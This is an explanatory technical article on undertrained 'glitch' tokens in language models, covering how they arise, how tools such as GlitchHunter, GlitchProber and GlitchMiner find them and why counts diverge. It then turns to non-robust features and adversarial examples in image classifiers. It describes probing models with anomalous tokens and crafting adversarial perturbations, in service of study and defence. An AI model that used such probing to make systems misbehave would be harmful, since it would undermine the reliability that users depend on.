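GPT-J matches what one would expect of untied embeddings. The tokens closest to its average embedding are all between 0.062 and 0.064 away from it. Vectors that had decayed to almost nothing would show this pattern, because each would be as far from the average as the average is from zero. Vectors that had never moved from very small starting values would show it too. Rumbelow and Watkins favoured the explanation that the vectors had barely moved, but they had no training checkpoints to check it.

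In either case, the strange tokens in GPT-J should have unusually short vectors. Land and Bartolo's results suggest this is true, since they chose their GPT-J candidates by the length of the input embedding and confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" among them. Rumbelow and Watkins's first guess, which they rejected, therefore seems to hold for GPT-J.

The two GPT-2 models use the same embeddings for input and output, so the output side determines where unseen tokens end up. Here too the strange tokens are all at nearly the same distance from the average, between 3.32 and 3.34 in GPT2-xl. They are probably in the same place, since Land and Bartolo found undertrained tokens in GPT-2 by their similar direction, though equal distances alone don't prove it.

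The shared push explains why these tokens form a group, but not why the group is near the centre in GPT2-small and at the edge in GPT2-xl. In GPT2-xl, the tokens near the centre are very common words such as " It", " That" and " This". Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models may have started from different initial values, but the cause is unknown.

### Why the output stays fluent

A model can reply grammatically to a prompt that contains an untrained vector because the network has no step that checks whether a vector is meaningful. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers, which it can do with any vector of the right size. Training adjusted the layers to work on the embeddings of other tokens, and they process the untrained vector the same way. The reply is fluent because the rest of the prompt is ordinary text and the words the model chooses from have well-trained output embeddings,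 but it may be about something other than what the prompt asked.

How much the untrained vector contributes depends partly on normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size before each block of the network processes them. Many recent models use a form called RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot w$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in the vector *x*, *w* is a set of learned weights, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction divides the vector by the typical size of its entries, so a short vector becomes longer. The table shows the effect when *ε* is one millionth and the weights are all one.

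| Typical entry before | Typical entry after | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 707 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Suppose an input embedding starts with entries of about 0.02, a common choice. The 100,000 steps of decay in the earlier example shrink them to about 0.001, and normalisation then scales them up to 0.71. The embedding still has its random initial direction, so the first block receives a meaningless vector at about 70% of normal strength.

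A vector as short as those in OLMoE stays tiny, because *ε* limits the enlargement to 1,000 times. In a Transformer, the usual design for language models, the first attention layer makes up for this by adding information from earlier positions in the text. Liu and colleagues point out that this happens even when the current token's vector is almost zero. After that layer, the position contains a blend of the preceding text and almost nothing from the token itself.

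If so, all fully decayed tokens should be interchangeable, and a request should get the same reply whichever of them it contains. But in 2023 ChatGPT answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". Some difference between the two vectors probably survived, either from their random starting values or from a few occurrences in training. Models do still seem to have trouble telling untrained tokens apart. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o would replace such a string with a wrong one and then fail to distinguish the two. OpenAI has not published these models' embeddings, so the link to vector geometry is inferred.

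### When the token finally appears

A token absent from the original training may appear later, for example when developers train the model further on another language. Normalisation then also affects the gradients that correct the token's embedding. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the gradient through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the length of its input vector, so very short embeddings can produce very large gradients in the early layers. OLMo 2's developers therefore stopped applying weight decay to embeddings, and the embeddings' lengths then settled at a reasonable level.

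A very short token vector usually causes little trouble in a transformer, because attention restores it to normal size after one layer. When Liu and colleagues shortened the vector of a token in the middle of a text from about 1 to 10<sup>−30</sup>, the gradient in Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 56 and 98. Attention can't restore the first token's vector this way, because there are no earlier tokens to draw on.

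The problem is worse in gated models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of the earlier text from one token to the next. The current token's vector controls how much of the summary the model reads out, and if that vector is near zero, the model reads out almost nothing. The vector at that position then stays near zero through several layers, and each normalisation can multiply the gradient by up to 1,000. Liu and colleagues measured gradient increases of more than 30 orders of magnitude.

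Gradients of that size can cancel a training step without causing an error message. Before each step, the training program adds up the squares of all the gradients to check whether they are too large. If any gradient exceeds about 1.84 × 10<sup>19</sup>, its square is too big for the standard number format, and the total becomes infinite. The program then divides every gradient by infinity, which gives zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch of text. The token that caused the overflow keeps its near-zero vector and can cause another overflow the next time it appears.

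When Liu and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu, about 20% of the training steps lost their corrections in this way. The vanished tokens in that model include pieces of Telugu words, so the text meant to teach them also triggered the failure. Checking the size of the input-embedding gradients separately from the rest fixed the problem, and the affected vectors recovered in a single step.

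## How are undertrained tokens found, and how many are there?

Training changes a token's embeddings, so anyone who can download a model can search it for undertrained tokens. Land and Bartolo do this in three steps. They check the tokenizer for entries that no text can produce, rank the other tokens by how suspicious their embeddings are, and test the most suspicious ones with prompts. Other researchers give the model simple tasks with each token and count the failures. These methods give very different counts. In Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirm 20 undertrained tokens out of 32,000, while a repetition test on the chat version of the same model yields 6,425 glitch tokens.

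### Checking the tokenizer

Land and Bartolo first use the tokenizer alone to find unreachable tokens, by converting each token to text and back. This check can also reveal software bugs. For example, the Gemma and Yi tokenizers had special tokens for HTML tags but split the tags into pieces before those tokens could match. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

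Some tokens can't go through this check because their bytes don't form a valid string on their own. For example, UTF-8 encodes a Chinese character as three or more bytes, and BPE can merge just the first two into a token, which nobody can type by itself.

Land and Bartolo leave these partial characters and the unreachable tokens out of the next two steps because it is hard to write a prompt that contains them, so their counts don't cover everything a model failed to learn. For example, Command R's 306 confirmed tokens do not include its more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens.

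### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

In the second step, Land and Bartolo give every remaining token a score, which they call an indicator. For a model with untied embeddings, the score is normally the length of the token's input embedding, and they treat the tokens with the shortest embeddings as the most suspicious.

In a model with tied embeddings, they use direction instead, because training pushes the vectors of unseen tokens the same way. This requires a few tokens that are known to be unused. If *R* is the set of these reference tokens and *u<sub>i</sub>* is the output embedding of token *i*, the indicator *C<sub>i</sub>* is the cosine distance between *u<sub>i</sub>* and the average reference embedding:

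$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} u_j \qquad\qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose the reference vector is (3, 4). A token at (6, 8) has a distance of 0, although its vector is twice as long, and would rank as more suspicious than a token at (4, −3), which has a distance of 1.

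Most models have some suitable reference tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applied Land and Bartolo's published tool to three code models. It used reserved tokens as the reference in CodeGemma and the spare vectors beyond the end of the vocabulary in Qwen 2.5 Coder. The dummy tokens in *MUTANT* are a cleaner reference, because its developers trained the models themselves and knew that these tokens never appeared in the training data.

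The exact formula seems to matter little. Gemma's embeddings all point in similar directions, which could hide the differences between tokens. Land and Bartolo therefore also tried subtracting the average embedding, removing the main shared direction and using straight-line distance. All four versions led to 49 confirmed tokens in GPT-2 Medium. The number ranged from 301 to 309 in Command R and from 2,889 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B, and no version was consistently best.

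### Testing the candidates

An indicator ranks tokens by how likely they are to be undertrained but doesn't give a cutoff, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% with their three prompts.

The first prompt presents its 19 completed copies as the output of a device that repeats its input exactly. The second gives an example in which an assistant explains that a nonsense word has no meaning, quoting the word at the start of its answer. A question about the candidate token's meaning follows, so the expected answer starts with the token. The third repeats the token several times in a row. After each prompt, the model generates three tokens, and the 1% limit applies to the highest probability it gives the candidate at any of those positions across all three prompts.

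A token that scores 1% even once is not confirmed, so the confirmed tokens are ones the model can hardly produce at all. But the test can confirm a token for the wrong reason. For instance, some models are strongly biased toward English and keep translating a foreign word instead of copying it.

### Do the indicators match the training data?

The developers of OLMo v1.7 gave Land and Bartolo the number of times each token occurred in the first pass through the model's training text. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts, both for rare tokens and across the full range of ten orders of magnitude.

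OLMo also shows what the 2% limit costs. Land and Bartolo ran their prompts on 49,575 tokens and found 191 that stayed below 1%. Testing only the 993 tokens with the shortest input embeddings found 175. With about a fiftieth of the work, they caught 92% of the cases and missed 16. (Their main results table lists 178 for this model, which is the count from one of the cosine variants.)

*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) provides a separate check using the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. In each of four models, these were the only high-numbered bytes whose embeddings were less than half as long as those of ordinary tokens.

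An embedding's length is a poorer guide to how often its token occurred. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises from 0.78 for tokens that occur about once in every 180 million to 1.11 for those that occur once in every 5,600, then falls to 1.05 for the most frequent tokens. These medians differ little given the large difference in frequency, so a single embedding's length is weak evidence of how rare its token was.

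In some models, embedding length is a misleading sign of undertraining. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) found that more frequent tokens tended to have longer embeddings in seven models. But in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correlation was negative (−0.46 and −0.29), and the shortest embeddings belonged to frequent tokens. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so Land and Bartolo's method uses direction instead of length and avoids the problem. The DeepSeek result is a reason to check the length indicator against known unused tokens before relying on it in a new model.

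### How many tokens are confirmed?

Land and Bartolo typically confirm 5% to 50% of the tokens they test, and the confirmed tokens make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows some of their results for models released up to 2024, including a few outside that range.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Share of tested tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 of 1,280 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
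| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 53 of 637 | 8% | 0.17% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 128 of 968 | 13% | 0.26% |
| Yi 9B | 64,000 | 245 of 1,278 | 19% | 0.38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 | 22% | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 of 5,117 | 62% | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 | 83% | 1.6% |

Because Land and Bartolo test only 2% of each vocabulary, they can confirm at most 2% as undertrained. This limit probably makes little difference for Mistral, where most of the tested tokens pass. In Qwen1.5 32B, however, 83% of the tested tokens fail, and some untested tokens would probably fail too. The true number for Qwen, and perhaps for Gemma 2B, is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

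The kinds of undertrained tokens vary with the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* reports that variable names and parts of them make up 44% of StarCoder2's undertrained tokens. Including punctuation and strings of capital letters brings the share to 64.8%. CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder have larger vocabularies that cover more languages, and most of their undertrained tokens are words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

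### Searching by behaviour

A behavioural search looks for tokens that the model mishandles, whatever the cause. Testing the whole vocabulary is the simplest method, but it is slow because the model has to write an answer for every token. Three tools are designed to find most of the failures with fewer tests. Their developers measure success by recall, the share of all known glitch tokens that the tool finds, and by precision, the share of reported tokens that are glitch tokens.

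**GlitchHunter.** Li et al. built this tool on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. It works as follows:

1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters of closely linked tokens.
3. Test a random 5% of each cluster on the model.
4. Discard the clusters whose samples contain no glitch tokens.
5. Repeat the process with the remaining tokens until no more clusters drop out.

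Li et al. ran GlitchHunter on eight open models. It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token. Average precision was 99.44% and average recall was 63.20%. For comparison, they ran k-means, the clustering method that led Rumbelow and Watkins to the first glitch tokens, and classed the tokens in the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space as glitch tokens. This gave 30% precision and 24% recall, so being near the centre is a weak sign of a glitch token.

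GlitchHunter can miss a glitch token that lies among normal ones, because a 5% sample of the cluster may not include the glitch token. GlitchHunter found only 45% of the known glitch tokens in the Chinese-English model ChatGLM-6B.

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded two kinds of internal values after the model had read a token. These were attention scores, which give the weight that each position in the text places on earlier positions, and values from the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. In Llama-2-7b-chat, both kinds differed between glitch tokens and normal tokens, with the largest differences in the later layers, from about the 19th of 32 onwards.

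To use this for detection, Zhang and colleagues run a repetition test on a random 10% of the vocabulary. They compress the model's internal values for each token to 75 numbers and train a standard classifier to separate the tokens that fail from those that pass. The classifier then sorts the other 90%, for which the model only has to read a prompt, not write an answer. They repeat the test on every token the classifier flags and drop those that pass.

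On five open models, GlitchProber took 89 minutes on average, compared with about 27 hours for testing every token. It found 64.47% of the glitch tokens. Its precision was necessarily 100%, because its last step applies the same test that defines a glitch token. Without that step, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.42 to 0.61, so the internal values alone are a fairly weak guide to which tokens will fail. The classifier also can't be used to explain why a token fails, because it learns only from passes and failures.

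In the same experiment, GlitchHunter's average recall was 26.52%, less than half the figure Li et al. reported. Much of the difference seems to come from the lists of known glitch tokens used to calculate recall. In Llama-2-7b-chat, GlitchHunter found more tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment (1,955) than in Li et al.'s (1,494). But Zhang and colleagues' list has 6,425 tokens for this model, while Li et al.'s list had about 2,300, judging from the recall they reported.

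**GlitchMiner.** This tool, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, searches for tokens that make the model unsure what to write next. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gives to token *i* as the next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when it is split equally between two tokens, and 6.9 when it is split equally among a thousand. GlitchMiner uses the slope of the entropy with respect to the input embedding to estimate which other input tokens would raise the entropy. It then tests the most promising ones with a repetition task and continues the search from there.

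This approach suits a token like " guiActiveUn", to which GPT-3 gave different answers at temperature zero, apparently because several continuations had almost equal scores. But it could miss a token that a model misreads with confidence. If a model responds to " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" at a probability near one, the entropy is close to zero even though the answer is wrong.

All three tools need access to the model's internals and rely on a behavioural test to decide what counts as a glitch token, so the number they find depends on the test.

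### Why the counts diverge

Several studies have tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose vocabularies have about 32,000 tokens. The figures marked "about" follow from the recall the studies report.

| Study | A token counts if | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | it ranks in the most suspicious 2% and stays below 1% probability in all three prompts | 20 | 53 |
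| Li et al. | the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length, after seeing worked examples | about 2,300 | about 1,020 |
| Zhang and colleagues | the model fails a single request to repeat it | 6,425 | about 2,780 |
| Tang and colleagues | the model fails a single request to repeat it | not tested | 3,058 |
| Tang and colleagues | the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length | not tested | 6,240 |

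Land and Bartolo tested the base models, while the others tested versions trained further to follow instructions. This difference alone is unlikely to explain why the highest count for Llama 2 7B is more than 300 times the lowest.

When Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, only 0.4% of the tokens failed, so the 2% limit doesn't explain most of the difference either. The much larger behavioural counts must come mainly from tests that are easier to fail.

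One difference is the wording of the request. Zhang and colleagues ask the model once, without examples, to repeat the token, and accept only an exact copy. Li et al. first show three completed examples and supply the opening words of the answer. They find far fewer glitch tokens in both models, even though they test each token on three tasks, which gives the model more chances to fail.

The count also depends on the threshold for failure. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and some other token 40%. At temperature zero, the model writes the wrong token, which counts as a failure in a behavioural test. The correct token still easily passes Land and Bartolo's test, where the threshold is 1%.

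Punctuation may cause further failures unrelated to training. Strings with no letters make up 36% to 48% of the glitch tokens that Li et al. find in three OpenAI models. Their prompts put each string between quotation marks. A tokenizer can merge a punctuation mark with the quotation mark next to it, and then the model never receives the token being tested. Land and Bartolo vary the quotation marks and spacing in their prompts to avoid this problem.

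Li et al.'s results show that many of their glitch tokens are not rare. Llama-2-13b-chat turned "wurden", an everyday German word meaning "were", into "werden". GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy". GPT-4 refused to repeat an insulting word, which was counted as a glitch token even though the refusal suggests that the model recognised the word. Across three collections of instructions and chat conversations, glitch tokens made up between 2% and 3.4% of the text on average. Undertrained tokens hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so they could not account for most of this share, though a few very common tokens could.

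A comparison of two Llama 2 models also suggests that rarity in the training data is not the main cause of glitch tokens. The 7B and 13B versions have the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, so a token that was rare for one was rare for the other. Yet Li et al. found that the two chat models share only 1,070 glitch tokens, about a third of those that glitch in either.

### Three definitions of a glitch token

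The largest recent counts come from Tang and colleagues, who needed a list of glitch tokens to evaluate a repair method. They tested every token in each vocabulary, including tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out. Their repetition, spelling and length tasks come from GlitchQuiz, which Tang and a partly different group presented at USENIX Security in 2026. When a token's bytes don't form a valid string, the model has to spell and count the bytes instead.

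They also report how many tokens remain under stricter definitions. The table gives these as shares of each vocabulary.

| Model | Fail repetition | Fail repetition or spelling | Fail any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.0% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
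| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Deepseek-vl2 | 8.6% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens fail only the length task. These failures are poor evidence of undertraining, since a word can appear often in the training data without the model learning how many letters it has.

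The repetition column is more relevant, because a token with an untrained embedding should be hard to copy. But it also includes failures with other causes, such as a dropped leading space, a corrected spelling or a refusal, so it is best read as a rough upper limit on the number of undertrained tokens that cause copying errors.

Land and Bartolo's counts are the better evidence for the narrower question of how many tokens lacked a training signal. Their method requires two signs of undertraining, an unusual embedding and a failure to produce the token even with generous help. In OLMo, they could also compare the embeddings with training counts. Their figure of 0.1% to 1% is conservative because it leaves out unreachable tokens, partial characters and milder cases. Even so, most of the 12% to 20% of tokens that fail GlitchQuiz are probably not severely undertrained.

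### Models without public weights

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' embeddings, so outsiders have to rely on the tokenizer and on prompts. Land and Bartolo tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tokens, such as "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative", that they had confirmed as undertrained in open models with vocabularies based on cl100k. The models failed on many of them.

One prompt presents the suspect strings as passwords in Python code, with an instruction to put each one on a separate line and a warning that any change will break the program. This wording produced fewer false alarms than others, since a password shouldn't be corrected or translated.

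For Anthropic's Claude 2, Land and Bartolo had a published tokenizer but no open model with the same vocabulary, so they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, because the shorter token is likely to be a fragment. For example, "CandidateFaciNum" is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these strings caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which fits other signs that Anthropic had changed the tokenizer.

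The same test can reveal which tokenizer a company uses. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2. This is consistent with evidence, from a leaked early version, that the model may derive from Llama 2 70B.

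## What is a non-robust feature?

A non-robust feature is a pattern that normally helps a model predict the right answer, but that a tiny change to the input can make point to a wrong one. Non-robust features cause errors even when the model had plenty to learn from, whereas undertrained tokens cause errors because it had too little. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to explain why tiny alterations fool image classifiers, and most of the evidence still concerns images.

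### Useful and robust features

Let *x* be a picture and *y* its label, +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature *f* is any rule that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how pointed the ears are. To put all features on the same scale, Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each one so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 1.

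A feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of pictures and labels, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The product *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so a high average means the feature predicts the label well.

Robustness depends on what an attacker may do to the picture. Let Δ(*x*) be the set of allowed changes and *δ* one of them. A feature is *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if

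$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here "min" is the lowest value the attacker can reach, so the formula gives the average after the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature is non-robust if this average falls below zero.

Suppose a dataset has five pictures of cats and five of dogs. The ear feature is +1 for four of the cats and one of the dogs, and −1 for the others. It matches the label in eight pictures and not in the other two, so its average is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A second feature measures a faint texture that makes certain pixels 0.01 brighter in every cat picture and 0.01 darker in every dog picture, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Dividing by 0.01 turns these values into +1 and −1, which match the label in all ten pictures, so the average is 1.0.

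Now suppose the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.015. This is 1.5 times the size of the texture signal, so it moves the texture feature by 1.5. Ears differ in brightness by 0.15 in either direction, so the same change moves the ear feature by only 0.1.

| Feature | Signal in the pixels | Average of *y*·*f*(*x*) | Worst shift | Average after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | ±0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
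| Texture | ±0.01 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The texture is the better predictor, and ordinary training rewards only prediction, so a classifier will rely on it heavily. An attacker can then push a cat's texture value from +1 to −0.5, on the dogs' side of zero, without visibly changing the picture. Adversarial training prevents this by training the model on the worst allowed version of each picture, which removes the advantage of using the texture.

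Whether a feature is robust also depends on the size of the allowed change. With a limit of 0.005 per pixel, the texture would keep an average of 0.5 and count as robust. People choose the limit to match what they would overlook, and human perception enters the definition only through this choice. For this reason Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out a loophole in the definition. Suppose a third feature measures random speckle, which is unrelated to the label and as easy to change as the texture. Combining it with the ears as 0.8 × ears + 0.6 × speckle gives a feature that averages 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it is useful. The worst change lowers that average by 0.08 through the ears and 0.90 through the speckle, to −0.50, so the combined feature is also non-robust, even though all of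 its predictive value comes from the ears.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous for the similar reason that every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than the idea behind it, but argue that their main experiment rules out such combinations.

### Training on wrong labels

The experiment tests whether the alterations that fool a classifier contain anything a new model can use on normal pictures. It has six steps:

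1. Train an ordinary classifier on normal, correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns every class a different one.
3. Alter the picture slightly so that the classifier puts it in the target class.
4. Label the altered picture with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
5. Train a new model on these pictures and labels in the ordinary way.
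6. Test the new model on normal pictures with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a version of the larger ImageNet collection reduced to nine classes. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the reduced ImageNet.

| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
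|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because every label in that training set was wrong. Suppose the rule labelled dogs as cats. A model that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. The only other thing in the training pictures that goes with the label "cat" is the alteration. If the alteration exploited a quirk of the first classifier, learning to recognise it would not help with unaltered pictures. The new model does far better than chance on those pictures, so alterations towards "cat" must resemble something in normal photographs of cats.

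This is also why the loophole doesn't explain the result. If the first classifier had relied on the mixture of ears and speckle, the attack would have changed mainly the speckle. The ears would have stayed the same but been paired with the wrong label, so the new model would have failed the test.

The random-label result is weaker evidence because a small alteration can nudge a robust feature, even though it can't reverse one. When the labels are random, the ears are initially unrelated to them, so even a shift of 0.1 towards the target creates a faint relation that a model can learn. Ilyas and colleagues note that Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they designed the fixed rule partly to exclude this leakage, since under that rule the robust features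 go with the wrong class.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, objected that the new model might just be copying the old one, whose judgements determined how the pictures were altered. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the result holds when the two models have different architectures, so the new model can't be reproducing the old one's weights. It could be copying the old one's features, but those features must work on normal pictures for the new model to pass the test. That answer seems right, because copying useless features from one model to another wouldn't make them useful.

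Other groups have repeated the fixed-rule result with lower scores. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 33.4% on CIFAR-10, and Nakkiran got 23.7% or 33.2%, depending on how he limited the alterations. In the 23.7% case, the new model gave another 40.4% of the test pictures the label that the rule assigns to their visible content, so it had learned both patterns, and the visible one more strongly.

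### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others. Non-robust features explain this transfer, because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures and found that the original adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures with higher test accuracy.

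Nakkiran tested whether adversarial examples could exist without any such shared pattern. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, changes the picture in small steps, each of which makes the target class more likely for the classifier under attack. He added a second goal. Ten other classifiers, trained the same way from different random starting points, had to keep giving the correct answer. If *L* is the loss, *f* the classifier under attack and *f<sub>i</sub>* one of the ten others, each step lowers

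$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

The results below are for CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 8/255 of the full range from black to white.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal pictures after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |
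| Share of normal pictures given the label the fixed rule would assign | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The examples almost always fooled the model they targeted, but they almost never transferred to other models. A model trained on them learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels, so it learned nothing from the alterations that applied to normal images.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns to exploit. Each picture was all black or all white apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran also trained a large network until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of just 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early gave a robust classifier, so the weakness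 came from overfitting, in which a network fits the chance details of its training set.

The two papers' findings are compatible, although their titles contradict each other. In a footnote citing Nakkiran's work, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and Engstrom and colleagues explain that they never meant to rule out bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would leave the non-robust features in place. Nakkiran agrees that the usual attack finds features. The remaining question is how common adversarial examples of each kind are, those caused by bugs and those caused by features.

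### Measuring the share of bugs

Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that neither adds nor removes a predictive pattern and instead exploits a blind spot of one trained model. To find such cases they train four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points and average the copies' outputs. They then compare the average output for the original picture with the average output for the altered one:

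$$S = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{original}}),\ \tilde f(x_{\text{altered}})\big)}{d}$$

Here *f̃* is the average output of the four copies, a list of probabilities for the classes. *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows the more they differ. The divisor *d* is the average distance between normal pictures of the original class and normal pictures of the false class. Suppose *d* is 0.80 for dogs and cats. If altering a dog picture moves the copies' output by 0.76, the score is 0.95, so the alteration changes the output about as much as replacing the dog with a cat. If it moves the output by only 0.02, the score is 0.025, and the alteration has little effect beyond the attacked model.

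The score measures transfer, so it identifies features only if transfer coincides with the presence of predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by repeating Nakkiran's retraining experiment. Models trained on non-transferable examples reached 11.3% accuracy on normal pictures with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for models trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

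The second check used the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes from training. Training with these changes pushes a model towards patterns that survive them, so an alteration that works through a real pattern should survive them too. The table shows the attacked model's answers for alterations of up to 16/255 per pixel.

| Adversarial pictures | Keep the false label after augmentation | Return to the correct label |
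|---|---|---|
| Usual attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Made not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

This strongly supports the distinction, because the augmentation test involves only the attacked model and doesn't use transfer. But it compares two extremes, since the non-transferable pictures came from an attack designed to produce them, and most real cases might fall in between.

Crawford and colleagues then used the score to evaluate attacks of several strengths on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They tested ordinary training, adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly while hardly raising the loss. The table gives the share of successful adversarial images that scored below 0.10 and are therefore likely bugs.

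| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary classifier, most of the weakest successful attacks are bugs, while at 8/255 nearly all successful attacks change predictive patterns. Both sides of the 2019 dispute were therefore describing a common kind of attack, but at different strengths. The adversarially trained model's high share of 42.8% at 5/255 comes from far fewer successful attacks, because that model still classified 78.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with only 0.7% for the ordinary one.

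Sharpness-aware training offers further evidence that there are two weaknesses, because it reduces only one of them. It cut the share of likely bugs at 1/255 by more than half, but the smallest per-pixel change that altered the predictive patterns averaged 0.013, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. Crawford and colleagues found the same division in a dataset of photographed house numbers.

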